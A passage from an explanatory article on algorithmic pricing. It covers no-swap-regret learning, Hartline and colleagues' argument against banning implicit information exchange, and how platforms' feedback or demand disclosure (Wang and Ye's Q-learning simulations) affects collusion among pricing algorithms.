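No fixed action earns more than 0 on average. A player without swap regret has to choose action 1 in the first half, since the change might never come. In the second half it can choose action 1 in at most half of the rounds, because otherwise it would have earned more by replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout the game. It also has to avoid action 3, because action 2 would have earned more. It therefore chooses action 2 in at least half of the second-half rounds, and averages at least 0.25 per round over the whole game. It gains because it adjusts its actions after the change.

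The full theorem replaces the changing situation with an opponent whose algorithm adjusts gradually, as exponential weights does. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a ban on all implicit information exchange would also ban learning that leads to competitive prices. They prefer statistical tests of deployment data, legal protection for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data that combines competitors' sensitive information.

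The theorem shows only that some games have this property, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may not be typical. In several pricing games, no-regret learners reach the Nash equilibrium. "Valuable information" in their sense is also very different from a landlord's confidential rent records. In its 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, the US Department of Justice objected to the sharing of such records.

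Exact counterfactual updating requires the rival's price, which is a simpler reason to be cautious about barring all competitor prices from pricing software. Such a rule would push firms toward realized-payoff updating or toward demand models that ignore the rival, and both can raise prices. Restricting only confidential data would avoid this, because firms could still use public prices.

### What a platform can do

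An online marketplace sees every seller's price and sales, so it could calculate the counterfactual profits itself. Banchio and Mantegazza consider how a platform could use feedback to prevent coupling and how little it would need to give. When goods are identical, a seller that knows its own cost and the demand curve needs only the lowest competing price to calculate these profits. In a first-price auction, a bidder needs only the highest competing bid. When products differ, the platform would have to estimate how many units each seller would have sold at other prices, and errors in that estimate would affect all sellers at once.

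However, the platform can't make a seller's algorithm use this feedback. With identical goods, a list of counterfactual profits also reveals the rival's price, which a patient algorithm with memory could use to learn how to respond to price cuts. In the search-ad auctions, revealing all bids lowered revenue when the bidders had both memory and foresight.

Information about demand can have unexpected effects too. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) simulates two firms that have no costs and sell identical goods. Demand at price p is either 10 − p or 6 − p, with equal probability. An intermediary knows which level of demand applies and may tell the firms before they set their prices. The firms use realized-payoff updating, remember the last period and choose from 11 prices.

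In standard theory, patient firms that collude benefit from knowing demand. They can charge the monopoly price in each state, 5 when demand is high and 3 when it is low, for an average joint profit of 17. Without the information they would always charge 4 and earn 16. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, so informed firms can sustain the monopoly prices only if β is at least about 0.6. Below that, they have to lower their price when demand is high, and if β is low enough they would earn more without the information.

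The Q-learners did the opposite, earning higher profits under full disclosure when β was low and under no disclosure when β was high. The same pattern appeared with logit demand. Wang and Ye conclude that restricting information could strengthen collusion between patient algorithms.

This doesn't test counterfactual feedback, because the signal is about demand, not what other prices would have earned. But it shows that a platform can't predict the effect of disclosure from theories about fully rational firms, so it would have to test a policy on the kinds of algorithms its sellers use.

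A platform also needs a reason to want lower prices. Asker and colleagues cite simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest in which a platform changes the design of its marketplace to limit collusion among sellers that use Q-learning. Buyers gain from the change, and the platform can too. Wang and Ye's intermediary, by contrast, shares the firms' interest in high profits, so it would have no reason to supply feedback that lowers prices.
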